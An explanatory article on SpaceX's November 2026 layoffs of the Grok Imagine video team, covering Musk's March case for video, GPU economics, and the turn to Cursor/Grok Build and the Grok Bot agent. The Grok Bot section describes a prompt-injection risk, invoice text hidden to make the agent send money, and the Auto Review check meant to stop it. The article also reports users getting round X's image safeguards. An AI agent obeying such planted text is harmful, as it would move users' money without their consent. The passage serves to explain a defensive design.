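# SpaceX's November 2026 layoffs in the Grok Imagine video team

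## The November 2026 layoffs and the product they hit

In the first half of November 2026, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, a tool that turns written descriptions into images and short videos. They belonged to the company's AI division, SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly a separate Musk company called xAI. Grok is the name of both the division's chatbot and its wider family of AI products. A handful of employees stayed to keep Grok Imagine running, and it remained available to the public. The division gave priority to tools that write software and to Grok Bot, an AI agent it had launched in beta in August to do office work on its own cloud computer.

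On 25 March, less than eight months before the layoffs, Musk wrote "We are doubling down" after OpenAI decided to close its own video product, Sora. Bloomberg reported the post in *Musk's xAI 'Doubling Down' on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). Neither Musk nor SpaceX appears to have publicly announced or explained the November cut. What is known comes from press accounts, which differ somewhat on how large the team was and how much of it remained.

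### What the press reported

The technology news site The Information first reported the layoffs on about 13 November, in *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. It said they had affected around 60 people over the previous week and "most of the team" behind the tool, citing unnamed people familiar with the situation.

Two Chinese summaries of that report, published the same day, give further details. Jiemian's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026) says that SpaceX kept only a few employees to maintain the product, which remained open to users but had an uncertain future without a dedicated development team. It also says that SpaceX was giving priority to coding tools and Grok Bot. A dispatch by the financial news service Cailian, republished by Eastmoney as *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工 仅留少数人员维持产品* (2026), gives the same facts in nearly the same order. Neither summary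 includes a comment from SpaceX, Musk or anyone who lost a job, and neither independently confirms the original report, so all three rely on the same anonymous sources.

The Information wrote that the layoffs happened "in the past week", which would mean between about 6 and 13 November. Cailian wrote "last week", which, read strictly, would mean 2 to 8 November, since 13 November was a Friday. The Information's report is the original and the better guide, and Cailian's wording is probably a loose translation of it.

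Two more accounts give different headcounts. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that the division cut a whole "multimodal" team of about 70, whose models handle pictures, video or sound as well as text. On 23 November The New York Times reported that Mike Nicolls, the division's president, had disbanded a team of 60.

These numbers can be reconciled. If SpaceX laid off about 60 of the team's roughly 70 members, then "most" is accurate, about ten people remained, and a reporter could fairly describe the team as gone. QbitAI may also have counted people who worked on images and sound for other Grok products, whom the other two outlets left out. It is unclear from the accounts whether the "few" who stayed numbered three or ten, and whether they came from the old team. Most importantly for the product, all three accounts indicate that Grok Imagine no longer has its own team to build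 the next version.

Later coverage is less clear about the dates. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, retold the New York Times story for an Irish trade site and seemed to place the end of the Grok Imagine team in September, in the same sentence as the end of an "AI tutoring programme". That is hard to reconcile with The Information's "past week". Most likely, the September date applies only to the tutoring programme, and the retelling combined the two events. Kitson adds that SpaceX also moved staff from a project called Digital Optimus to work on Grok's core functions. Grok Imagine was one of several projects that the division dropped or shrank in the autumn. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, likewise cited it as an example of the internal projects that Musk was sidelining.

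Public updates to Grok Imagine continued after the layoffs. On 14 November, a day after the cuts became news, the Grok Imagine account announced that people could now make images and videos inside the main Grok assistant, without going to a separate place. TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026) found no new model, prices or usage limits in the announcement, and no statement that the separate Imagine service would close. The Grok account presented the change as part of a plan to combine more of the division's products in one application.

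The announcement is weak evidence that the generator is still being developed. Moving an existing generator into another application takes product engineering but hardly any research, and the work may well have been finished before the layoffs. The move also suits a company that wants to keep the feature without a separate team, because the people who run the assistant can maintain video once it is built in. Legal trouble over the tool's output has continued after the layoffs. On 1 December, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported a state lawsuit over sexual images of real children.

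### Grok Imagine from July 2025 to November 2026

Grok Imagine turns a written description or a picture into an image or a clip a few seconds long, with sound. It makes still images with an xAI model called Aurora, which is "autoregressive", meaning that it predicts each piece of a picture from the pieces already in place. According to Noqta's *xAI's Grok Imagine Hits 1.2 Billion Videos in a Month*, xAI released the first version of the tool in July 2025, and it made six-second animated clips.

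According to Cliprise, a vendor of AI video tools, the first users were subscribers to X Premium, the paid tier of Musk's social network X. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* notes that xAI built its generator into a social network, whereas Google, OpenAI and Runway offered theirs as standalone products or through programming interfaces. People could make a clip and post it in the same place.

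That arrangement also contributed to the product's worst episode. Late in 2025 Grok Imagine became able to make explicit images, and users almost immediately began making sexual pictures of women and children without consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were about three million revealing pictures, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children, according to TechSpot. X later added safeguards against sexualised images of real people, but many users reportedly got round them. The European Commission opened an investigation.

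xAI meanwhile kept developing the tool quickly. On 28 January 2026 it opened an API, the kind of interface through which other companies' software can send requests to a model. Developers could now order video from text, video from a still image, or changes to an existing video, all with matching sound. The interface treats each order as a deferred job, as TestingCatalog explains: the customer's program submits a request, receives an identification number, and comes back for the finished file later. A chatbot can begin its reply within a second or so and stream the rest. A video takes longer to make and is of little use until it is whole.

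Version 1.0 followed on 2 February. According to Cliprise, it raised the maximum clip length from eight seconds to ten, at 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels), and handled follow-up instructions better, so users could change one element of a scene without starting again. Characters' voices became more expressive and matched their lip movements. Some users chained extensions into continuous 26-second scenes, which Noqta notes had no cuts or editing.

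Ethan He, a team member who had previously worked at Nvidia and Meta, wrote on LinkedIn that the project had had "almost nothing" six months earlier. Version 1.0 came three months after version 0.9. Artificial Intelligence Pulse's *xAI Unveils Grok Imagine 1.0* (2026) reports both details, along with xAI's figure of 1.245 billion videos in 30 days.

That works out to more than 41 million videos a day, or about 480 every second. The count is xAI's own, and it measures clips, not how many people made them or how much they paid. Someone who runs the same prompt five times to get one usable result adds five to the total. Cliprise points out that the count predates the wider opening to developers, so nearly all the clips must have come from people using xAI's own apps and X. The figure shows heavy use, but whether that was good for SpaceX depends on whether the clips brought in more than they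 cost.

The next video model, version 1.5, animated a single still image. In the preview that The Decoder described, users supplied the image and explained how the camera should move and what pace and atmosphere they wanted. The model kept the original details and lighting, and users could join several shots into a longer sequence with a consistent look. On 17 June xAI announced the model together with a faster variant, Video 1.5 Fast. The Tech Outlook's *xAI introduces its new image-to-video model, Grok Imagine Video 1.5* reports that the model produced sound effects, background noise and speech in the same pass as the video, which helped synchronize the sound with the action.

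In July, according to TecStudio's chronology, Video 1.5 began accepting text, images and voices as references and producing video at up to 1080p, more than twice as many pixels as 720p. Late that month xAI added tools for editing photographs, changing their style and removing backgrounds. Doroshenko, in *Grok Imagine навчився переодягати людей та малювати мерч*, saw the product turning into a full photo editor. In August xAI released Imagine Image 2.0, a model for still pictures. Its selling points were precise editing, automatic resizing and better lettering inside images, according to iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026).

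The pace seems to have dropped after that. The main event of the autumn came on 23 October, when the Grok Imagine account presented a seven-minute version of the *Odyssey* as the first episode of a series, and credited the production company Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker as collaborators (EconoTimes, *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of 'The Odyssey'*, 2026). Fifteen months earlier, the tool made six-second clips. Within about three weeks of the episode, most of the people who had built the tool had lost their jobs. The quiet after August may mean that the division had already begun to withdraw support, but a few months without a new model would also be normal for a team working on a bigger one.

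### From xAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence

xAI merged into SpaceX in February 2026, and Musk reorganised it within days. At a staff meeting on 11 February, which he later made public on X, he divided the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, Imagine, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told the staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). On paper, Imagine ranked alongside the chatbot, but nine months later its team was the only one of the four that SpaceX broke up.

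People were already leaving when Musk drew up that plan. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks, bringing the losses to half of the founding team. One of the co-founders was Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety. xAI confirmed that it had laid people off as part of the reorganisation. The departures also affected the video team. The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* lists Hang Gao, who had contributed to Grok Imagine, among the departing engineers.

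Part of the explanation may lie in how SpaceX runs its engineering. SatNews (2026) described a clash between xAI's academic research habits and the rigid, milestone-based management of the Starship rocket and Starlink satellite programmes. Bloomberg reported in *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) that Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer, took over in June the team of several hundred experts who train Grok in subjects from finance to science. His appointment shows that SpaceX managers were taking charge of parts of the division well before Nicolls disbanded the video team. It does not prove a culture clash, and researchers were also leaving for other reasons, several of them to start companies.

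Computing deals were also changing the division. In early May xAI agreed to supply computing capacity to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and it soon made a similar deal with Google. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, observed on 8 June that the income from these deals would go straight to SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public. SpaceX listed on the stock market later that month.

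By July the new direction was visible in the products. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5, the division's first model since the listing, more as a tool for coding and agent work than as a consumer chatbot. The division had trained it with Cursor, a coding start-up SpaceX was buying for $60 billion. Around the time that deal closed, in mid-August, Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind". Pearl's *Not 'Used to Losing'* (2026) takes the quote from The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders, so it deserves the same caution as the first report of the layoffs.

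The division was called xAI at the time of the merger, SpaceXAI by July, and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) by November. The coverage is confusing to follow because journalists have not kept up with the changes. Jiemian, for example, still used "xAI" in its summary of the November layoffs.

### The chips behind the decision

Sixty salaries are a small expense for a company that can pay $60 billion for a start-up. GPUs, the specialised chips AI companies use to train and run their models, are the scarcer resource. According to Kitson, Musk has pressed his technical staff to care more about revenue per GPU than about scores on technical tests. A popular product can still do badly by that measure if it earns little for the GPUs it uses.

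Each clip a user orders requires inference, which means running a trained model to answer a request. The usual measure of whether such a service makes money is its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. A service with a good gross margin can still be a poor use of chips because of their opportunity cost, which is what they would have earned in their best other use.

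Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour on one GPU costs SpaceX $2 to provide and that the videos made in that hour bring in $3. SpaceX makes a profit of $1, a gross margin of one third. If another company would pay $5 to rent the same hour, SpaceX is giving up a profit of $3 to earn that $1. Most companies would have to guess what a better use of their GPUs could earn, but SpaceX already has customers who rent computing capacity by the month.

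Laying off a development team frees only some of those chips. The layoffs immediately release the capacity that the team would have used to train and test its next models, but as long as Grok Imagine stays open, it still needs GPUs to generate every clip. To recover the rest, SpaceX would have to limit how much video people can make, charge more for it, or close the tool.

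## Musk's March 2026 case for expanding video generation

Musk made his case for video in a few short posts on X over six days. On 25 March, the day after OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, he wrote that the next Grok Imagine release "will be epic" and that xAI was doubling down, as quoted in Business Today's *As OpenAI exits Sora, Elon Musk turns spotlight on Grok Imagine* (2026). By 27 March he had added "Big release next week", according to Kanchwala's *Elon Musk Teases 'Big' Update For Grok Imagine* (2026).

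On 30 March, Musk replied to a discussion on X about why he kept pushing Grok Imagine while others left the field, and about reports that Sora had been losing OpenAI roughly $1 million a day. He wrote that AI's future lies mainly in "video understanding and generation", because photons can carry far more information per second than any other means of communicating. He called both abilities "essential tools for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities). He also said Imagine had a "positive gross margin" and was "not a money loser". The full text is in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reacts To OpenAI Shutting Down Sora* (2026).

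### The argument in steps

Put together, the posts amount to something like this:

1. OpenAI's exit leaves people who want AI video looking for another supplier, and xAI has a product ready for them.
2. Vision carries more information per second than any other channel, so an AI with general intelligence must be able to understand and generate video.
3. Grok Imagine already earns more than it costs to run, so expanding it need not drain money from the rest of the company.
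4. xAI should therefore put more into Grok Imagine.

Musk never laid out the argument this way, and its first step is partly the press's interpretation. Bloomberg described him as seizing an opening that OpenAI had left, but in his own posts that week he only announced a release. Bloomberg's interpretation is reasonable given the timing.

The commercial opening is a reason to hurry, since Sora's users would soon choose a replacement. Musk's claim that AGI requires video generation is a reason to build it even at a loss. His claim about margin answers the objection that video costs too much, which was the obvious objection in a week when many people were discussing Sora's losses. The case is fairly robust because either the AGI claim or the business claim, if true, would be enough to justify developing video.

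By "photons" Musk must mean sight, because the light in an optical fibre can just as well carry text. Rough arithmetic supports his technical claim. A person reads about four words a second, which is around 200 bits of plain text. A second of uncompressed 720p video at 24 frames is about 530 million bits. Much of each frame repeats the one before it, so compression can remove around 99 percent of the data, but that still leaves thousands of times more than the text.

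Bits are a poor measure of what a model can learn, though. Most of the bits in a video encode details like the texture of walls and leaves, and one sentence can state a fact that hours of footage would never reveal. A better version of the argument is that a model can learn directly from video what people rarely write down, such as how cloth folds, how a glass tips before it falls or how a face changes in mid-sentence.

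Even this version of the argument supports work on understanding video more than work on generating it. A robot has to interpret what its cameras record, but it does not obviously need to make ten-second videos for subscribers. Musk's case for generation also depends on the premise that a model learns how the world behaves by learning to generate pictures of it. The technical dispute is over that premise, and Musk did not argue for it in his posts.

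Musk's claim was about gross margin, which excludes the costs of research, engineering and long-term development, as IBTimes UK pointed out. xAI had published no revenue figures for the tool. Days before the claim, LatestLY reported that xAI had restricted Grok Imagine to subscribers of SuperGrok, its paid plan, because of surging demand. Free users' clips use computing capacity but bring in no subscription revenue, so cutting those users off could turn a negative margin positive without adding customers. Musk's claim may therefore have been true on 30 March but not in January. Whether it was true also depends on how xAI divided subscription income between video and the chatbot, since a SuperGrok fee pays for both.

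### Grok Imagine's standing in March 2026

Musk had some grounds for confidence, because Grok Imagine had recently overtaken Sora and Google's Veo 3.1 on DesignArena, a site that ranks AI models by having people choose between their outputs side by side. Kanchwala reported the lead without giving scores. Such rankings don't measure what a clip cost to make or how many failed attempts came before it.

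Its price was probably a stronger selling point. At the February launch, developers paid $4.20 for a minute of Grok Imagine 1.0 video with sound, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Google charged $12 for Veo 3.1 Preview, and OpenAI charged $30 for Sora 2 Pro. Grok Imagine was also faster, averaging 110 seconds per video against 448 for Sora 2 Pro in measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. However, the low price gives some reason to doubt the margin claim. xAI could charge a seventh of OpenAI's price and still cover its costs only if its model was much cheaper to run or OpenAI had been charging a large markup.

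The count of 1.245 billion videos, which TechSpot quoted from an xAI post, was almost two months old by the end of March and apparently predated the restriction to subscribers. It therefore cannot show how heavily people were using Grok Imagine when Musk said the service had a positive margin. The heavy use and the positive margin may belong to two different versions of the service, one mostly free and the other paid.

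Early data suggest that OpenAI left only a modest opening and that others were already moving into it. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* (2026) used iPhone and Android app figures from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. In the week of the announcement, the Chinese app Kling gained about 100,000 weekly users, a 4 percent rise that brought it to 2.6 million. Kling was already in first place, with an average of 7.8 million monthly users in March against Sora's 4.7 million. It was also a serious competitor on price and speed. Its 2.5 Turbo model cost the same per minute as Grok Imagine, though without sound, and took 89 seconds per video. One week of app data is limited evidence, however, and it leaves out developers who used Sora through its API. Musk could also put his generator in front of everyone on X, an advantage Kling lacked.

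Grok Imagine's reputation was a handicap with advertisers and film studios looking for a replacement for Sora. Business Today reported that Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked the tool over its explicit images, and that India's technology ministry had sent X a formal notice.

### What Musk promised and what xAI released

Musk made two more promises on 3 April. He first wrote that Imagine 2.0 needed a few more weeks of training and would bring major upgrades in speech, audio and the consistency of faces. Later that day he announced a Pro mode for April, with images and video at 1080p. The only detailed record of these promises seems to be BASENOR's *xAI Imagine 2.0* (2026), a Tesla accessory shop's blog post that lists the original X posts by time. In July, according to Loupia's *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (2026), Musk promised a full-length film by the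 end of the year.

| Promise | Made | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A "big release next week" | Late March | Quality mode, for still images, on 3 April |
| Imagine 2.0 after a few weeks of training | 3 April | Video 1.5 in June; a 2.0 model for still images in August |
| 1080p images and video within the month | 3 April | 1080p video on 31 July |
| A full-length film by the end of 2026 | July | A seven-minute first episode in October |

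Quality mode came out on the Friday of the promised week. xAI (2026) said that it ran on the company's most advanced image model and offered finer detail, better lettering and more creative control. Although the mode makes still pictures, it can also help with video. When xAI later let Video 1.5 work from a written description alone, it had the image model draw a picture and the video model animate it, so a better picture gives the video a better start. xAI advertised this benefit to businesses on 6 May in *Grok Imagine Quality Mode API* (2026), suggesting that they combine the image model with its video tools to make advertisements and social media clips.

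The next step towards longer video was Agent Mode, an editing tool launched in beta on 1 May. It planned a film, generated six-second clips and joined them on one large canvas, so users could make longer films without a model that could generate longer shots. Codersera's *Grok Imagine Agent Mode* (2026) put the cheapest plan that included Agent Mode at $30 a month.

xAI released a new video model to developers as a preview on 3 June, two months after Musk had said that Imagine 2.0 was a few weeks away. It made video at up to 720p, according to xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026). That was no sharper than the February version. xAI dates the full release to 16 June, a day earlier than press reports do. xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) lists clearer speech, better-timed sound and movement with fewer distortions. The faster variant made a six-second clip in about 25 seconds, down from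 more than 40 with the previous model. Musk had promised speech and audio upgrades for 2.0, so version 1.5 may be the same project under a different number, but xAI does not seem to have said so.

Users got 1080p video on 31 July, three months after the date Musk had given. The same update let Video 1.5 generate a clip from text without a starting picture. The new model had lacked this feature for eight weeks, although xAI had offered it to developers with its earlier model since January. According to xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026), the update's picture and voice references went first to American subscribers on two of the higher-priced plans and would reach everyone else within days.

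Image 2.0 came out on 7 August. It could draw characters, places and props separately in one consistent style, which the division presented as a step toward full video production, according to DataNorth's *SpaceXAI releases Grok Imagine Image 2.0*. On 5 September the division released a video agent on the web and phones, built on Image 2.0 and meant to keep a story coherent from shot to shot (BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, 2026). The agent appears to have been the last Grok Imagine release before the layoffs. No video model called 2.0 seems to have come out.

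The team did much of what Musk had announced, though mostly late. It released something in nearly every month from April to September, but it produced only one new generation of the video model in that time. Much of the remaining work went into still images and tools for joining short clips together.

Grok Imagine clips last 15 seconds, according to Loupia, so the seven-minute *Odyssey* episode needed at least 28 of them. A 90-minute film would need 360, with the same faces, costumes and light in all of them. A director and a production company also had to edit the episode's clips together, so a watchable result still took skilled human work.

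Musk shared the episode on X in late October, the last public sign found of his interest in Grok Imagine before the layoffs. He does not appear to have explained the change of course since then or retracted what he wrote in March.

Musk's margin claim is consistent with the layoffs. In March he was answering people who thought that video lost money, and a product can be profitable but still earn too little revenue per GPU, the standard he applied later. The AGI claim is harder to reconcile with the layoffs. If generating video is essential to AGI, low revenue is a poor reason to dismiss the people working on it, unless SpaceX expects to get the ability some other way, perhaps by building it into the main Grok models or buying it from another company.

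## The case for giving priority to coding tools and agents

The case for the cuts is that the chips and staff used for Grok Imagine would be more valuable to SpaceX in coding tools and agents. Businesses pay heavily for AI that writes software and does office work, and SpaceX trails Anthropic and OpenAI in that market. Grok Imagine was popular, but it was one of several good video generators.

Musk and Nicolls made this argument to their staff, not the public. Most of the evidence comes from the New York Times report of 23 November, which ITHome's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026) retells in the most detail. The Times saw some of the internal messages, so this evidence is firmer than the anonymous accounts of the layoffs.

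### Musk's revenue-per-GPU rule

In August Musk told his AI engineers that competitiveness depended on revenue per GPU. He warned that companies that could not cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting out their computing power (Faisal, 2026, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*).

As an invented example, suppose a video tool brings in $30 million a month on 10,000 GPUs and a coding tool brings in $8 million on 1,000. The video tool earns $3,000 per GPU and the coding tool $8,000, so the rule ranks the coding tool higher. The company can raise either figure by charging more or by serving the same customers with fewer chips.

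These figures are averages, but a decision to move chips should depend on what the next chip would earn. If the coding tool already has enough GPUs for all its customers, another 9,000 would add no revenue. The rule therefore supports moving chips only where customers are waiting for them.

Musk enforced the rule closely by having some engineers explain their GPU use every week in a group chat with hundreds of members, where he also posted data showing that SpaceX was behind. In August he briefly renamed the chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) also reports. He warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company trailed could lose their job, and called such waste a betrayal of the team. Udinmwen links the threat to the rental business, since Anthropic and Google were paying billions for the same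 kind of capacity.

The chat's new name was probably meant more as a rebuke than as a plan, because Musk had said that companies end up renting out their chips when their own products don't make money. The New York Times reported that the Imagine team's share of computing power was already shrinking before the layoffs, which may help explain why the 2.0 video model Musk had promised never appeared.

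The closest thing to an official reason for disbanding the team came from Nicolls's internal memo, which said the change would align the organisation and its resources with "critical business priorities". At a staff meeting the same month, he repeatedly said that SpaceX was behind Anthropic in AI.

### How scarce the chips were

SpaceX's management said on its August earnings call that demand for AI computing was growing by 200 percent a year and supply by only 20 percent, according to the summary in StatementDog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would be two and a half times as high after one year. SpaceX sells computing capacity, so it has an interest in describing the market this way, but its customers' willingness to sign large contracts also suggests that demand is outgrowing supply.

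xAI was not always short of chips. In 2025 it used less than half the capacity of Colossus, its first data centre, in Memphis. Several executives suggested renting out the idle part, but ITHome says Musk refused until Anthropic approached him in April 2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that mismatched chips and delays in the links to other data centres had made the site hard to use for Grok. SpaceX had therefore rented out some GPUs that it was struggling to use itself.

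This history makes it less likely that video was depriving the main Grok models of computing power. It does not weaken the opportunity cost argument, because using even an otherwise idle GPU for video gives up income once someone will rent it. The history also suggests a simple reason for the change of course since March. When Musk wrote that xAI was "doubling down", he was still unwilling to rent out spare capacity, so using it for video sacrificed little income. By November outside customers were paying for the same kind of capacity, so Musk could have reached a different decision without changing his opinion of video.

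### Cursor, now Grok Build

Cursor is a code editor with AI agents built in. A programmer describes a change, and an agent finds the relevant files, edits them and can run the program to test the change. SpaceX bought Cursor because its own position in coding was weak. According to a Bloomberg report that Pearl cites, even xAI's employees often wrote code with Anthropic's Claude instead of Grok.

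Outside developers were also losing interest in Grok. The investor Tunguz tracked xAI's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The traffic grew to nearly 6 trillion tokens a week between August and November 2025, but had fallen by April 2026. Tunguz calls coding the most important market in AI, ahead of chatbots, search and image generation. Tunguz argues that to win it, a company needs computing power, which xAI had, a way to reach customers, which Cursor had, and good models.

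Cursor relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sold competing coding tools. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* presents the purchase as a way out of that dependence. The purchase also gave SpaceX records of how programmers edit code and respond to a model's suggestions. These records show which suggested code programmers kept and which they deleted, so SpaceX can use them to train a model that writes more useful code.

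SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership in April that gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor, and SpaceX said in June that it would. The deal closed on 14 August. SpaceX paid in shares, with the exchange ratio based on a $60 billion valuation of Cursor, according to ifeng's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026).

Musk was on a video call with Cursor's staff when he made his remark about having fallen behind, on the day SpaceX announced that the purchase was complete. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* reports that he added that he wasn't used to losing. According to Pearl, Musk also praised Anthropic and contrasted the division with Tesla and SpaceX, which he called dominant in their markets. He reportedly said that AI would become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX needed to build it before others did. That gives him a reason to concentrate on the most capable general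 models even if they earn little at first.

Through the partnership, Cursor had already helped SpaceX build Grok 4.5. SpaceX trained the model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 GPUs, using data rich in code, science, engineering and mathematics, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Grok 4.5 became the default model in Grok Build, which then ran only in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Grok 4.6 followed in August. When it announced the acquisition, Cursor promised customers more capable models at lower cost, because it could now train on SpaceX's GPUs.

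On 30 November SpaceX gave the Cursor editor and the terminal tool a single name, Grok Build. Both now use Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model files and tools and carries out the model's commands. In *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, Bonifacic (2026) attributes Cursor's popularity to the harness.

SpaceX also rewrote the product, and says it now runs three to ten times faster. According to Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*, a small team expected the work to take months but finished it in a few weeks using Grok Build's own agents. The new window for managing agents can run dozens or even hundreds of them at once. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, sees checking the agents' work as the next bottleneck.

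### How Grok Bot carries out a task

Grok Bot started as an internal prototype that employees used for sales, marketing, office administration and fixing bugs. The division opened it to outside customers on 11 August (SpaceXAI, *Introducing Grok Bot*, 2026). Users write to a Bot as they would to a colleague. For example, an office manager could ask one to copy the week's invoices from Gmail into the company's accounting software and stop before paying any of them.

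The app sends the request to Cursor's servers, which route it to one of the division's own models or an outside company's. The Bot then works in the cloud on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot* explains that this machine has a browser, file storage and a terminal. If the manager has connected Gmail, the Bot can fetch the invoices directly. If the accounting software has no such connection, the Bot opens the website and fills in the forms on screen.

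A separate model called Auto Review checks the Bot's actions before they run. Most actions go ahead without interrupting the manager. If Auto Review requires permission for a step, such as a payment, the Bot shows the manager a card with the details. The manager can allow it once, allow similar actions in future, or refuse.

Auto Review treats only the user's own messages as requests. This matters because an invoice could contain hidden text telling the Bot to send money to a stranger. SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* advises customers not to rely on Auto Review alone and to give a Bot only the access it needs.

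The Bot can sign in with saved passwords that are hidden from the model. If a website requires a CAPTCHA or a passkey, the Bot hands the screen to the manager and continues afterwards. Otherwise, the manager can switch off their own computer while the Bot works. They can also demonstrate a task once, and the Bot will save the steps as a routine to repeat on a schedule.

One person can run several Bots, which can message each other and pass work along, with one coordinating the others. All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, so a login saved for one is available to the rest. According to SpaceXAI, the Bots can also send programming tasks to Cursor's coding agents, which run on separate machines.

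Grok Bot and Grok Build both need a model that can plan a long task, use software and recover from mistakes, so an improvement to Grok's core model is likely to help both. Better video generation would do little for either. Grok Bot also runs on Cursor's accounts and servers, which gave SpaceX another reason to develop the two products together.

### The companions and Digital Optimus

SpaceX cut two other projects in the months before it disbanded the Imagine team. In September it shut down its AI companions, animated characters that spoke with users. One of them, Ani, would undress on request. Like Grok Imagine, the companions were consumer entertainment with sexual content, which was hard to reconcile with selling software to large companies.

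Digital Optimus was a SpaceX and Tesla project to train Grok to do the work of an office employee, beginning with the video games *Diablo* and *League of Legends*. Games were probably useful practice because a player has to read a changing screen and respond with a mouse and keyboard. The project fell short of Musk's expectations, and in the autumn its Tesla engineers moved to work on Grok's core models and coding, ITHome reports.

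SpaceX kept Grok Bot, an agent that customers could already use, and dropped Digital Optimus, a more experimental agent aimed at much the same work. It was therefore not simply choosing agents over entertainment. A preference for finished products does not neatly explain the Grok Imagine layoffs either, because Grok Imagine was also a finished product with paying users.

### Objections to the strategy

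Judging projects by revenue per GPU favours immediate income over research. A training run earns nothing until it produces something to sell, and SpaceX could have rented out the GPUs that trained Grok 4.5. If the company applied the measure strictly, it would stop training models and rent out every chip. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, observes that by Musk's measure the company's smartest move may be to help its rivals win.

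One reply is that SpaceX has not applied the rule so strictly. It is still training Grok and moved engineers to the core models, which earn money only through the products built on them. Renting out chips can also pay for research while Grok catches up. Nicolas Owens, an analyst at Morningstar, expects rental to earn more than SpaceX's own AI products because Grok does not currently lead the market, but only in the short term. Rental customers can leave at short notice, so SpaceX has good reason to develop its own products.

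Making exceptions for promising research justifies continued work on Grok better than it justifies the layoffs. SpaceX would have to judge which research is promising, and it can't do that from current revenue per GPU. Musk claimed in March that AGI needs video generation, which would give video research long-term value that current revenue doesn't measure. Allocating GPUs by revenue is a reason to limit how many free clips people can make, but a much weaker reason to lay off 60 people who know how to build video models.

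SpaceX was also, as The Information put it in July, "late to the party" in both coding models and voice agents. Musk described Grok 4.5 as roughly comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 but much faster, which at best put SpaceX level with a rival that already had the customers. Four months later Nicolls was still telling staff they were behind. In video, by contrast, Grok Imagine had recently led at least one public ranking.

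Supporters of the purchase reply that SpaceX can compete on price. Semafor argued that the rising cost of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, left room for a cheaper Grok, and that Cursor's data would help improve Grok. The argument is plausible, since a distant third place in a very large market can be worth more than first place in a small one. But Grok Imagine was also a fast, cheap challenger, and SpaceX still decided it was not worth a full team. The strategy can work only if low prices bring in more money per GPU in coding than they did in video.

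Ownership by SpaceX may also make Cursor less attractive. According to Ehsan's *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (2026), developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between AI companies. Two weeks after the deal closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would not supply future models to Cursor and would withdraw its existing ones, with 12 November as the proposed last day. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

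The dispute has done limited damage so far. OpenAI's existing models stayed available after 12 November, with no new end date announced, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Grok Build also supports models from Anthropic, Google and others. The dispute still strengthens the case for concentrating on Grok, because a coding tool that could lose access to other companies' models needs a strong model of its own.

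### Early results for Grok Build and Grok Bot

ifeng reports that Cursor contributed $608 million to SpaceX's revenue between 14 August and the end of September, an annual rate of about $4.6 billion. Sacra had estimated an annual rate of $4 billion in May. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that the business kept growing through the takeover.

Most of those customers came before SpaceX owned Cursor, so the revenue is weak evidence of Grok's appeal. When customers use other companies' models, SpaceX has to pay those companies and keeps only part of the revenue. Cursor's revenue per GPU looks high because these requests do not run on the GPUs SpaceX has reserved for Grok. If users switch to Grok, SpaceX will keep more of each payment but need more of its own GPUs to serve them.

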